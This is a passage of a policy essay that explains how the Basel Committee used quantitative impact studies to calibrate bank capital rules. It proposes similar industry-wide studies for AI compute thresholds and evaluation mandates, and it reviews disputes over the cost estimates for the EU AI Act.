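# Quantitative impact studies as a model for testing frontier AI rules before they bind

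## What a quantitative impact study is, and which AI rules it could test

In a quantitative impact study (QIS), firms apply a draft rule to their own data and report the result before the rule binds. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees international capital standards, ran several of these studies between 2001 and 2006, while it was rewriting the rules on how much loss-absorbing funding a bank must hold. Banks calculated from their own books what each draft would require of them and reported the results. The committee then changed the numbers and asked again. Could governments test AI safety rules in the same way, across the whole industry, before those rules bind anyone? So far they have mostly relied on officials and consultants to estimate from outside what an AI law would cost.

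### What the banks were calculating

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and borrowing, which it has to repay in full. Capital is the rest, chiefly shareholders' money, and it takes the first losses. Regulators set a minimum for it. They multiply each of the bank's assets by a weight for its riskiness, add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets, and require capital of at least 8% of that total:

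minimum capital = 8% × the sum of (weight × amount lent)

A loan of 100 at a 100% weight therefore needs 8 of capital. The same loan at a 50% weight needs 4, and the bank can use the other 4 to support more lending. Because the 8% is fixed, the cost of a capital rule to a bank depends mostly on the weights.

In the oldest international rules, the weights came from a short table. A newer option, the internal ratings-based approach, puts the bank's own risk estimates into a formula that the supervisors write. The probability of default is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year. The loss given default is the share of the loan that the bank would then lose after selling any collateral. A bank that estimates these at 1% and 45% expects to lose 0.45 a year on a loan of 100. Capital is meant to cover years far worse than the average, so the formula turns the two estimates into a larger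 sum. The Basel Committee stressed in its *Overview Paper for the Impact Study* (2002) that banks would not determine their own requirement directly, since the supervisors kept control of the formula. Even so, a bank that estimates a lower probability of default needs less capital for the same loan.

The committee's standards come in three generations, and each country writes them into its own law. Basel I (1988) used the short table and generally required as much capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a sound one. The Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2004) kept the 8% and brought in the banks' own estimates, after drafts in 1999, 2001 and 2003 and three impact studies. Basel III, which followed the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, raised the required amount and quality of capital, and a later part set a minimum for what a bank's own models may produce.

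### The parts of a study

The instructions for the Basel Committee's *QIS 2*, sent to banks in 2001, show how such a study works. The study started with a draft rule complete enough to calculate with. Each bank took its loan book as it stood on a date in 2000 or early 2001 and worked out what the draft would require for it. Banks entered their answers in an Excel workbook with locked cells, so that every return had the same format and the committee could compare them. They put any comments on a separate sheet.

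The instructions required large international banks to include at least 80% of their group's exposures by value, because some groups keep one type of lending in one subsidiary, and data from that subsidiary alone would mislead. Banks also had to run the old and new rules on the same loans. Suppose a bank has 1,000 of loans, all at a 100% risk weight, and so needs 80 of capital under the current rules. It can run the new formula on only 600 of those loans, and gets 45. Comparing 45 with 80 makes the draft appear to cut the bank's requirement by 44%. But those 600 need 48 under the current rules, so the cut on those loans is about 6%.

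Many banks lacked the data in the form the draft assumed. The committee accepted estimates if they were well founded and the bank's supervisor agreed to them. Banks whose records used another definition of default had to say which one. For collateral, the committee suggested that banks could work from a random sample of their loan files, and a bank that could not produce a reliable figure was to leave the table empty.

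Each bank sent its return first to the national supervisor that already oversaw it. The supervisor discussed the figures with the bank and sorted out problems before the deadline. The committee promised to keep the data confidential and to give the industry overall results that would not reveal any single bank's balance sheet. It admitted that the questionnaire was long and burdensome, but argued, as one reason to cooperate, that good data would reduce the need for a buffer against uncertainty, the extra margin that regulators add when they do not know what their draft will do.

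For the third study, in October 2002, the committee expected more than 200 banks from over 40 countries to take part. It called the exercise a "field test", and this was the first study to cover a complete set of proposed requirements. Banks had until 20 December to answer, and the committee planned a revised draft for the following spring.

The Basel Committee could revise its draft because it had a target. It had said repeatedly that it wanted the total minimum capital in the banking system to stay roughly the same, while banks that adopted the more advanced methods should gain something from doing so. It could therefore compare the results banks reported with that aim and see whether the numbers in the draft were too high or too low. Choosing a rule's numbers so that it has the intended effect is called calibration, and it is the main purpose of a QIS. The committee also warned that outcomes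 in practice might differ from the field test, and planned a year in which banks would calculate under both the old and new rules before the new rules took effect.

### Estimates from outside

In an ordinary impact assessment, the numbers come instead from officials or consultants, who work out what a typical firm would have to do, estimate the cost, and multiply it by the number of firms they think the law will reach. The European Union's AI Act was assessed this way, and the argument that followed is a fair test of the method.

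In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) broke compliance down into tasks such as checking data, writing documentation and training staff. They took time estimates from the German statistical office's standard tables and priced the time at €32 an hour. The tasks added up to about 343 hours, or €10,977, for one AI system. Outside services and extra staff brought the figure to €29,277 a year, which is 17% of the €170,000 they assumed an average system costs to develop. They also assumed that 10% of systems would count as "high-risk" and bear these costs. Stakeholders commented on the figures in workshops and a questionnaire, but the calculation was for a hypothetical system.

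Three months later, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), written for a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's study, objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggested that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all European spending on AI. The arithmetic supports this, since the higher of the two EU investment forecasts in the Commission's study totals about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. Applying the 17% only to the 10% of systems that the study treated as high-risk gives €3.1 billion. The Commission thought the high-risk share could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, which gives a range of €1.5 billion to €4.6 billion.

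CEPS was right about the error, but its own 10% was a weak assumption. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, Mueller conceded that the debate depended on what fraction of systems the law would treat as high-risk.

The other dispute was over what firms already do. The Commission told Tech Monitor that companies have to make their products robust and accurate anyway to sell them, so the law does not add that cost. Mueller answered that if this were true, nobody would need the law. The same disagreement explains Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business, which included a full quality management system. Renda and colleagues had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS pointed out that a firm that already has one would pay much less.

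Both disputes are about facts internal to firms: how many of their products the draft would cover, and how much of the required work they already do. A QIS would have asked each firm to check its products against the draft and report both. It would not have settled the political disagreement, and firms that dislike a rule have an incentive to report high costs, but a supervisor can question each line of a firm's return. Without such returns, the cost estimates have stayed far apart. A later opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, still has the contested figure in its headline, while the industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts compliance at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*.

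For *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), commissioned by the UK government, Frontier Economics interviewed seven AI firms and held a workshop with seven more. To estimate the compliance cost of a high-risk product, it applied a British wage of £30.35 an hour to the EU study's estimates of the minutes each task takes. It then added staff and services, halved the total because AI firms would already be doing some of the work, and added certification. This came to £33,906 per product for a small or medium-sized firm. The government department supplied a risk rating for each sector and a percentage for each rating, which together implied that 8% of AI firms would pay this cost.

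The weakness of this approach shows when the model compares a central AI regulator with existing sector regulators. Frontier Economics assumed that sector regulators would be more precise and would ban half as many firms, so the model found that bans under the central regulator would cost the market twice as much revenue. The consultants acknowledged that their assumption drove this result and that much of the evidence they wanted did not exist.

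The government's own assessment had the same problem on a larger scale. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) estimated that ministers' preferred option, a light approach through existing regulators, would cost £387 million over ten years, and that a central regulator with EU-style requirements would cost £7.6 billion. For businesses that merely use AI, officials assumed that 10% would act on the lighter rules and 40% on the heavier ones, and that complying with the lighter rules would cost a tenth as much. Those two guesses alone create a fortyfold difference in that group's compliance costs.

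Desk estimates are quick, need nobody's cooperation, and can include effects that no firm's records contain, such as whether regulation makes customers trust AI more. Some exercises fall between the two methods. For DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), interviewers asked firms from eight European countries, mostly through their chief executives, how the draft Act would affect them. This put the draft in front of the people who would have to comply. But the sample was not representative, as DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged, and an interview about a rule provides much weaker evidence than a worked calculation under it.

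### Compute thresholds and evaluation mandates

A QIS needs a rule that firms can apply to something they already have. Much AI legislation does not meet this condition. In 2023 the European Parliament's version of the AI Act would have required developers of large models to achieve "appropriate levels" of safety, predictability and several other qualities, which each firm could have interpreted differently when reporting its results. Renda and colleagues had earlier described a similar problem among certification bodies, which found it hard to estimate the cost of a check when nobody had defined the requirements or the test procedure. Two kinds of AI rule come closer to something a firm could calculate or perform.

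One rule that a quantitative impact study could test is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer had to notify the Commission. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do.

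The other is the evaluation mandate, a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or to have it tested. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network without human help. The Parliament's draft contained an early mandate that would have required developers to assess a model before putting it on the market, using methods such as model evaluation and involving independent experts.

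The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, published a desk study called *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in 2023. It counted the models that different thresholds would catch and estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's draft for each. In December 2023 it found no private-sector model above 10^26 FLOP, two between 10^25 and 10^26, and eight between 10^24 and 10^25. For a model at 10^24, it budgeted for five extra staff for three months of internal testing (€362,500), an outside evaluation (€101,162), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). These costs came to 1.34% of the investment in the model, compared with 0.07% for a model at 10^26. The counts are now out of date. The cost estimates relied on public sources, expert interviews and comparisons with industries such as medical devices, and the analysts described their calculations as back-of-the-envelope.

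A study run with the developers would replace those guesses with their records, and it could help to calibrate two things. The first is who is covered, including where the line goes and which computation counts towards it. The second is what the covered developers must do: which tests to run, with how much effort, and what result triggers a further duty. The two interact. On The Future Society's figures, a line at 10^25 would have caught two models at roughly €1 million each, and a line at 10^24 would have caught ten for a total of about €8.6 million. Compared with investments of €60 million and upwards per model, neither cost is large enough to decide where the line should go. A better reason to move it would be evidence that models just below it are as dangerous as models just above, and developers would have to run the draft tests on both to find out.

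## How repeated rounds changed the Basel II numbers

Basel II had to keep total capital roughly level while rewarding banks that adopted the advanced methods. With the results of its second study, QIS 2, in 2001, the Basel Committee specified that capital under the simplest new approach should match existing requirements on average, and that moving to a more demanding approach should bring a modest reduction in capital. It repeated both aims when it settled the rules in 2004. It did not say either time how large the reduction should be, or how much total capital could change and still count as level.

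Basel II offered three approaches to credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In the standardised approach, supervisors set the weights in a table, partly according to the borrower's external credit rating. The other two were versions of the internal ratings-based approach. In the foundation version, banks estimated the probability of default for loans to companies, governments and other banks, and supervisors fixed the loss given default. In the advanced version, banks estimated both. The 8% ratio was fixed, and the Basel Committee's *Overview of The New Basel Capital Accord* (2003) also kept the definition of capital unchanged, so the committee could reach its target only by changing how banks calculated risk-weighted assets.

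### QIS 2 and the flatter curve

QIS 2 began in April 2001 and tested a draft that the Basel Committee had published in January. The headline results concerned large banks in the G10, the group of industrial countries whose supervisors made up the committee. "Large" meant diversified, internationally active and holding more than €3 billion of Tier 1 (core) capital. The committee reported that these banks' credit-risk requirements would rise by 6% under the standardised approach and 14% under the foundation approach, and fall by about 5% under the advanced approach.

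The foundation approach therefore required more capital than the simple one, the opposite of what the committee wanted. American Banker's *How the Basel Panel Stumbled in Credit Risk* reported that a bank's capital requirement rose as its risk management improved, so it had no reason to qualify. The draft also introduced a requirement for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. With that included, the foundation approach required 24% more capital than the existing rules.

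Much of the excess came from the formula for loans to companies. The formula's risk-weight curve, which plots its output against the probability of default, was steep in the January version. In November, the Basel Committee's *Potential Modifications to the Committee's Proposals* (2001) offered a flatter curve for testing. The table shows the capital that each version required for an unsecured loan of 100.

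| Probability of default | January 2001 draft | November 2001 version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 2% | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| 5% | 26.5 | 14.8 |
| 10% | 38.6 | 21.0 |

The existing rules required 8 in capital for every loan in this table. The new curve would require the same for a company with a 1% probability of default, less for safer companies and more for riskier ones. The requirement would rise with risk much less steeply than under the January curve.

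The formula itself shows how the committee got there. It estimates the share of similar borrowers that would default in a very bad year, then converts that share into a loss:

capital = loss given default × maturity factor × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

PD is the probability of default, N is the standard normal cumulative distribution and G is its inverse. The 0.999 represents a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. R is the correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. For a loan with a 1% probability of default, R is about 0.16 and the N term is 11.8%, so in the bad year about 12 in 100 such borrowers default instead of one. At a loss given default of 50%, the bank loses 5.9 per 100 lent. Multiplying this by a maturity factor of 1.35, which allows for the length of the loan, gives 8.0.

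The January version used a milder year, one in two hundred, with a fixed correlation of 0.20, and raised the result with a separate multiplier. The November version dropped the multiplier, moved to the harsher year, and let the correlation fall from 0.20 for the safest borrowers to 0.10 for the riskiest. At a correlation of 0.20, the new formula would still require 9.8 for the 1% loan, close to the old 10.0, so nearly all of the reduction for that loan came from the lower correlation.

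The Basel Committee took up the changes to correlation because total required capital had come out too high, and a lower correlation was a convenient way to reduce it. This is a weakness in the process. Correlation describes how companies tend to fail together, so a change to it should rest on evidence about defaults. The committee did also cite research by its working groups and feedback from the industry.

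### QIS 2.5, portfolio by portfolio

Before adopting the new curve, the committee asked large banks to recalculate in an extra round called QIS 2.5, and gave them less than a month. Thirty-eight banks returned results, including 35 that had taken part in QIS 2. They also tested several smaller changes, including more credit for collateral and separate curves for mortgages and other household lending.

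The Basel Committee's *Results of Quantitative Impact Study 2.5* (2002) reported that credit-risk requirements under the foundation approach would fall by 8%, whereas QIS 2 had shown a rise of 14%. With operational risk included, the total would be 2% above the existing rules, down from 24% in QIS 2. Both totals depended on an assumption about operational risk, because the committee added 10% of current minimum capital instead of using figures calculated by the banks.

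The committee also broke the results down by type of borrower. A portfolio's effect on the total is its share of current capital multiplied by the percentage change in its requirement. For example, the requirement for loans to governments more than tripled, but these loans accounted for only 1% of current capital, so they added about two percentage points to the total. The table applies this calculation to the committee's figures, using the QIS 2.5 shares for both rounds.

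| Borrowers | Share of current capital | Change in QIS 2 | Points added to total | Change in QIS 2.5 | Points added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 65% | +22% | +14.3 | −7% | −4.6 |
| Governments | 1% | +238% | +2.4 | +215% | +2.2 |
| Other banks | 8% | +49% | +3.9 | +47% | +3.8 |
| Households | 26% | −28% | −7.3 | −37% | −9.6 |
| All | 100% | | +13.3 | | −8.3 |

The totals match the committee's +14% and −8% to within rounding. Between the two rounds, the total fell by about 22 percentage points, 19 of them from company loans.

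The flatter curve was not necessarily responsible for all 19. QIS 2.5 also let banks subtract specific provisions, the money they had already set aside against particular bad loans, from the requirement on those loans. The committee estimated that this change alone lowered requirements by 12% on average. Because banks tested the changes together, the published figures do not separate the effect of the curve from that of the provisions. Measuring each effect requires asking for the calculation with each change applied in turn.

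Results also varied widely around the average. Requirements fell at 24 of the 38 banks, by as much as 35%, and rose at the other 14, by as much as 52%. Some banks had used newer data than in QIS 2 or left out subsidiaries, and several could not find all their collateral in their own systems. The committee warned that these problems limited direct comparison between the rounds. The direction of the change is still reliable, because anyone can check from the formula that the new curve requires less capital for all but the safest company loans.

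### QIS 3: the whole package

QIS 3, the 2002 field test, added the parts that QIS 2.5 had left out, such as shareholdings and securitised loans (loans pooled and sold on as securities). The Basel Committee had to send out a corrected workbook soon after the launch because some of its formulas and links were wrong. The committee counted more than 350 participating banks from 43 countries. According to its *Supplementary Information on QIS3* (2003), 365 banks completed the standardised calculation, 159 the foundation one and 74 the advanced one.

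For large G10 banks, total requirements would rise by 11% under the standardised approach and 3% under the foundation approach, and fall by 2% under the advanced approach. Under that last approach, the new operational-risk requirement would add 11%, roughly offsetting a 13% fall in credit requirements.

For smaller G10 banks, the total capital requirement rose by 3% under the standardised approach and fell by 19% under the foundation approach, largely because these banks lend more to households and the new formulas required relatively little capital for mortgages. The committee also compared the two approaches for the same set of banks, which removes the effect of different samples. Moving from the standardised to the foundation approach lowered the requirement by 7 percentage points for large banks and 20 for smaller ones. The incentive to switch was arguably modest for large banks but not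 for smaller ones.

These figures already included changes that the committee had made after seeing the first returns. The main changes to the standardised approach were a 35% weight for home mortgages, where most countries had used 50%, and a lower weight for overdue loans against which the bank had already made large provisions (Jeanneau, 2003, *Recent initiatives by Basel-based committees and the Financial Stability Forum*). Banks could also use a new method for operational risk if their supervisor agreed. For household loans under the internal ratings-based approach, the committee set a minimum loss given default of 10% for mortgages and a minimum probability of default of 0.03% for all household lending (Risk.net, *QIS3 results released by Basel Committee*). A US slide presentation, *Basel's Third Quantitative Impact Study* (2003), put the effect of the mortgage minimum at 1% and the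 effect of the new operational-risk method at 3%. Both effects were small compared with the 22-point difference between QIS 2 and QIS 2.5.

The committee concluded that the draft now met its objectives, and its secretary general, Danièle Nouy, called the results convincing. John Hawke, the US Comptroller of the Currency and one of the main American bank supervisors, disagreed. In Institutional Investor's *Basel Under Threat*, he called the results "not reliable" because banks had lacked data and misunderstood some of the rules, and he asked for another study.

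Hawke had good grounds, because the American slides described the data as best-efforts figures that supervisors had not reviewed, and warned of substantial margins of error for individual banks. The G10 average also hid differences between countries. Under the advanced approach, the 22 participating US groups showed a 6% fall, compared with 2% for the G10. Risk.net reported that the consultancy Mercer Oliver Wyman estimated a fall of 10% to 15% for the 30 largest US banks, which the Japanese banks' figures had masked.

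The committee thought QIS 3 overstated the requirements, partly because banks had not identified all the collateral and cancellable credit lines that would lower them. It presented this as reassuring. But if so, the true cut under the advanced approach was larger than 2%, and further from the target.

### Expected losses and the 1.06 factor

The formulas changed again after QIS 3. In October 2003, after receiving more than 200 comments on that year's draft, the committee decided to require capital only for unexpected losses. The earlier formula had also required capital for expected (average-year) losses, which banks normally cover with provisions.

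Under the Basel Committee's new proposal, a bank would compare its expected losses with its provisions. It would deduct any shortfall from its capital, and could count a surplus as capital up to a limit. The committee acknowledged that it might have to recalibrate the formulas to keep overall capital requirements at the level it wanted.

It did so with a single multiplier. According to the Basel Committee's *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals*, issued in May 2004, the best estimate of the scaling factor was 1.06. The committee had taken the QIS 3 returns, adjusted them for the new treatment of expected losses, and compared the result with its target. A bank whose formulas produce 1,000 of credit risk-weighted assets would therefore calculate:

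1,000 × 1.06 = 1,060, and 8% of 1,060 = 84.8

A bank that would need 80 in credit capital without the 1.06 scaling factor needs 84.8 with it. The factor implies that the adjusted formulas had produced only about 94% of the credit capital the Basel Committee was aiming for (1 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 0.943).

The committee wanted to keep the overall level of capital separate from the design so that it could later raise or lower the total without reopening formulas its members had spent years negotiating. The drawback is that one multiplier applies equally to every loan, although the change it was offsetting affected some loans more than others.

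The November 2001 curve, used here only as an illustration, shows the effect. It required capital of 8.0 per 100 lent for a loan with a 1% probability of default. Removing the expected loss of 0.5 (100 × 1% × 50%) leaves 7.5, and multiplying by 1.06 restores it to about 8.0. For a loan with a 5% probability of default, the curve required 14.8. Removing the expected loss of 2.5 leaves 12.3, which the factor raises only to 13.0. Total capital can therefore match its target while the requirement shifts slightly towards safer loans. The bank must still cover the expected loss of 2.5 with provisions or deduct the shortfall from its capital, so 13.0 understates what it must set aside for the riskier loan.

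The committee called 1.06 an estimate and promised to review it before the rules took effect. It was prepared to act if the review showed that the rules would miss the target for overall capital.

### QIS 5 and the decision to leave the factor alone

That review came with QIS 5, for which national supervisors collected data in late 2005, after smaller national exercises known as QIS 4. The study covered 31 countries, including every G10 country except the United States, which contributed limited data from its own QIS 4. This time the workbooks included the treatment of expected losses and the 1.06 factor, so the results showed whether the factor had its intended effect.

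The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) estimated that minimum required capital at large G10 banks would fall by 6.8% on average if each bank used the approach it was most likely to adopt. It would fall by 1.3% under the foundation approach and 7.1% under the advanced approach. The average was close to the advanced result because 72% of these banks planned to use that approach and none planned to use the standardised one. Their required Tier 1 capital alone would fall by 10.6%. At smaller G10 banks, total required capital would fall by 11.3%.

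Mortgages accounted for most of the reduction, taking six to eight points off the total for large banks. Operational risk, which had helped keep the total level in QIS 3 by adding ten or eleven points, now added about six.

The committee had said it would correct a miss, and it could do so by changing the scaling factor. With a factor of 1.06, requirements stood at 93.2% of the old level. If the factor applied to a bank's whole requirement, raising it to about 1.14 (1.06 ÷ 0.932) would have restored the old total. Because it applies only to credit risk, the factor needed would have been higher.

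In May 2006 the Basel Committee (2006) decided to leave the factor at 1.06, citing two main reasons. Economic conditions in most countries had been better during QIS 4 and QIS 5 than during QIS 3, which had affected the results by an amount the committee could not measure. The data were also still uncertain, especially the banks' estimates of how much they would lose on defaulted loans during a downturn. The committee added that it expected supervisors to make sure banks kept a solid capital base throughout the economic cycle.

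The argument about the economy has some force. In good years fewer borrowers default, banks lower their estimates, and a formula that depends on those estimates requires less capital. In a recession, some of the 6.8% drop would reverse. But the same reasoning casts doubt on the 1.06 factor. The committee had derived it from QIS 3 in 2002, when some countries were in a downturn and estimated risks were higher. A factor that keeps capital level in bad times will leave it below the old level in average times. The committee discounted the 2005 results because times were good, but it had not adjusted the 2002 results for the downturn.

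QIS 5 confirmed the other half of the target, a clear incentive to adopt advanced methods. Among large G10 banks that had calculated more than one approach, the foundation approach required 13.3% less capital than the standardised one, and the advanced approach required 5.1% less than the foundation one. Providing this incentive meant lower total capital. The committee had never stated how large a fall it would tolerate, so nobody could show that 6.8% was too much.

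### The trading-book rules of 2016 and 2019

After the financial crisis, the committee used the same method on a different set of rules, the capital requirements for banks' trading books. A trading book holds the securities and derivatives that a bank intends to trade, and the requirements cover market risk, the risk of losses when prices move. After heavy trading losses from 2007 to 2009, the committee quickly raised the requirements in a package known as Basel 2.5, then began a full redesign.

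In November 2015 the Basel Committee (2015) published interim results from 44 banks. The draft would have raised market-risk requirements by 74% on a weighted average, in which large trading banks count for more, but by only 18% for the median bank. One bank heavily influenced the average. The draft would have raised the banks' overall capital requirements by 4.7%, or by 2.3% without the bank with the most market risk.

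The committee adjusted the calibration that December and issued the final rules in January 2016. The Basel Committee (2016) now estimated a weighted average increase of 40% and a median increase of 22%. It also said it would keep monitoring the impact before the rules took effect.

The monitoring showed that, as banks began building the systems they would need, the requirements were coming out higher than the committee had expected. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) proposed cutting the weights for interest-rate risk by 20% to 40% and those for shares and foreign exchange by 25% to 50%. The 2016 rules also did not let banks use their internal models for prices with too little trading data, and required a separate, harsher calculation instead. Many prices that looked suitable for modelling failed the data test, and this part of the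 rules cost far more than the committee had estimated.

The final revision in January 2019 cut the interest-rate weights by 30% and the foreign-exchange weights by 50%, and relaxed the data test. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision endorse finalised market risk capital framework* (2019) gives a weighted average increase in market risk capital of about 22%, compared with about 40% under the 2016 version.

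That comparison probably understates the size of the correction. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) gives market risk's share of all risk-weighted assets at 37 banks, using data from the end of 2017. The share was 4.4% under Basel 2.5, 7.2% under the 2016 rules and 5.3% under the 2019 rules. With other risk-weighted assets held constant, those shares imply that the 2016 rules raised the market risk requirement by nearly 70% from its Basel 2.5 level, and the 2019 rules by 22%, the increase the committee reported. The 40% was the committee's estimate published in 2016, before banks had built the systems to apply the rules.

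The figures for the 2019 version have weaknesses too. For the prices that banks could not model, the committee replaced each bank's reported requirement with the median of the sample, then cut it by 60% to reflect the relaxed rules. It also assumed that banks would keep using models wherever they already did, although the new tests could force some trading desks to stop. Part of the "after" figure was therefore an outside estimate of the kind that a QIS is supposed to replace. Results again varied widely around the average. Requirements would fall by 19% or more for a quarter of the banks and rise by at least 58% for another quarter.

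### Level capital and enough capital

In every Basel II round, the committee compared the draft with the existing rules. It could therefore learn whether capital requirements would rise or fall, but not whether the existing requirements were high enough.

Basel II kept the basic market-risk rules for the trading book that had been in place since 1996. In the QIS 3 results for large banks under the foundation approach, the trading book added zero points to the total. That figure reflected how little the requirement had changed, not whether it was high enough. After the crisis, the Basel Committee concluded that the 1996 rules could not ensure that banks would withstand severe market stress. The models behind the rules left out losses with less than a 1% chance of occurring. As trading in credit grew in the early 2000s, banks had also built up large credit positions with too little capital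 behind them.

The committee's timetable brought in Basel II's simpler approaches at the end of 2006 and the advanced ones at the end of 2007, when the crisis had already begun. Banks had made most of the failed loans and trades under the older rules, so the crisis did not test the new formulas. But the committee's target was the level of capital under those older rules. If that level was too low, a new rule that reproduced it would also require too little capital, and QIS 5 suggested that Basel II would require even less for large banks.

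Another defence is that the rules set only a minimum. In *Continued progress toward Basel II* (2004), the Basel Committee said it expected international banks to operate above that minimum, and that supervisors would review whether each bank held enough capital for its own risks. Some support for this came from QIS 5, in which banks outside the G10 and Europe held noticeably more capital than the rules required. The committee attributed this to the judgement of managers, markets and supervisors. But the committee was relying on supervisors to make up any shortfall, and the studies measured only the minimum, not how much extra capital supervisors would require.

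The best defense of quantitative impact studies is that they are meant to estimate a draft rule's effects, while the regulator chooses the target. The old capital requirement was a convenient target for Basel II because every bank could already calculate it, and because governments that disagreed about how much capital was enough could still agree to keep the total unchanged. An AI regulator setting a compute threshold would have no such baseline, so it would have to state which models it wants to cover before a study could show whether the threshold is right.

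Even after the crisis, the Basel Committee found it hard to say how much capital was enough. It had based the new trading-book weights on periods of market stress, a direct attempt to measure potential losses. When the data showed a larger increase in capital requirements than it had planned, it cut some of those weights by a third or a half in 2019. Some of the other changes that year corrected real flaws, such as a rule that counted the same currency risk twice. But the committee said it cut the interest-rate and foreign-exchange weights to keep the overall level "broadly consistent with the Committee's original expectation".

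## Why banks gave different answers for the same loans

The Basel Committee wanted banks with riskier loans to need more capital, so it expected the results to vary somewhat. But because banks supplied their own risk estimates, two banks with identical loans could also need different amounts. American regulators ran into this problem in QIS 4 and found a way to measure it.

### QIS 4 in the United States

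Four US agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), launched the study on 29 October 2004. Twenty-six institutions took part, and together they held more than 57% of US banking assets, according to the FDIC's *Basel II and the Potential Effect on Insured Institutions*. The agencies asked only about Basel II's advanced approaches, the only ones they planned to allow, and added a questionnaire about how each bank had produced its figures.

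Participants worked on a best-efforts basis. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), they did not have to meet any minimum standard for complying with the draft, and supervisors did not check the returns. Many banks said their systems were still under development. The agencies nevertheless considered the data better than those from QIS 3, because many banks had improved their systems since then.

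Across the 26 institutions, total minimum capital fell by 15.5%, compared with 6% for the US banks in QIS 3. The 15.5% is the fall in effective capital, which is what a bank would still need after counting its existing provisions for loan losses. The US instructions left out the 1.06 scaling factor, but applying it to the whole requirement would still have left a fall of about 10% (84.5 × 1.06 = 89.6).

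In QIS 4, the rules would have cut the group's total capital requirement by 15.5%, but the median bank's requirement fell by 26%. The figures differ because large banks make up more of the total, while the median counts each bank equally. Suppose one bank needs 100 under the old rules and two others need 10 each. The large bank's requirement falls by 5%, to 95, and the small banks' requirements fall by 30%, to 7 each. The total falls from 120 to 109, or 9%, while the median fall is 30%. In QIS 4, a few of the larger participants made the overall reduction smaller in this way, and most participants would have had a cut deeper than 15.5%.

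The next table adds the spread across banks, which FDIC chairman Powell (2005) reported to the Senate in *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*. The rows for individual portfolios exclude provisions because the agencies could not assign them to particular types of loan.

| Portfolio | Share of current requirement | Change, all banks together | Change, median bank | Range across banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
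| Companies, banks and governments | 33.9% | −22% | −30% | −80% to +56% |
| Income-producing property | 4.0% | −41% | −53% | −79% to +30% |
| Home equity credit lines | 6.1% | −74% | −79% | −99% to +92% |
| Other home mortgages | 11.1% | −61% | −73% | −99% to −18% |
| Credit cards | 6.1% | +66% | +63% | −90% to +416% |
| Whole bank, effective capital | 100% | −15.5% | −26% | −47% to +56% |

Home equity lines, which let owners borrow against their house, and other mortgages together lowered the total by 11.4 percentage points. The capital required for an ordinary mortgage of 100 fell from 4 to about 1.5. Credit cards added 4 points, and the new requirement for operational risk added 9.

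Some of the widest ranges mean little because a bank with very few credit card loans counted as much as a card specialist, and some banks gave extremely rough estimates for portfolios that hardly mattered to them. The Federal Reserve found a much narrower spread on cards among banks with large card businesses, but the spread on mortgages remained wide even among banks that held a lot of them.

### The same loans at different banks

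In April 2005 the agencies announced that they would investigate both the fall and the spread before proposing a rule. They concentrated on the six or seven largest banks that would have to adopt Basel II, which they thought were further ahead in preparing for it. The spread might have reflected real differences in risk among the banks' borrowers, so the agencies compared the banks' estimates for loans that several of them held.

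American banks often share very large company loans, so several banks lend to the same company under the same agreement. The agencies asked a group of participants for the risk estimates they had assigned to a set of these loans, then took one bank's capital requirement as a benchmark. According to Powell, other banks' requirements for identical loans ranged from 30% below the benchmark to 190% above it. If the benchmark bank needed $5 of capital, the others would have needed between $3.50 and $14.50.

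Banks do not share mortgages in this way, so the agencies described hypothetical ones. One had a borrower with a credit score of 720, a loan for 80% of the house's value, an interest rate fixed for five years and then adjusted annually, and at least three years of payments already made. Each bank reported the estimates it would use for such a loan. The resulting risk weights ran from 5% to 80%, which means capital of 0.4 to 6.4 for a loan of 100. The agencies also had banks sort their whole mortgage books by credit score and loan size relative to the house's value, and material differences remained.

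Some banks also tended to produce lower requirements than others across the whole set of company loans. Random errors would have made a bank too low on some loans and too high on others, and would mostly have cancelled out. A consistent difference carries through to the bank's total capital. The comparison could not show whether any bank had chosen low estimates on purpose.

The agencies concluded that differences in data and method mattered more than differences in the banks' loans. A bank that is better at recovering money from failing borrowers may truly lose less on the same loan, but that could hardly explain a sixteenfold difference between mortgages with the same features.

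### What the banks had done differently

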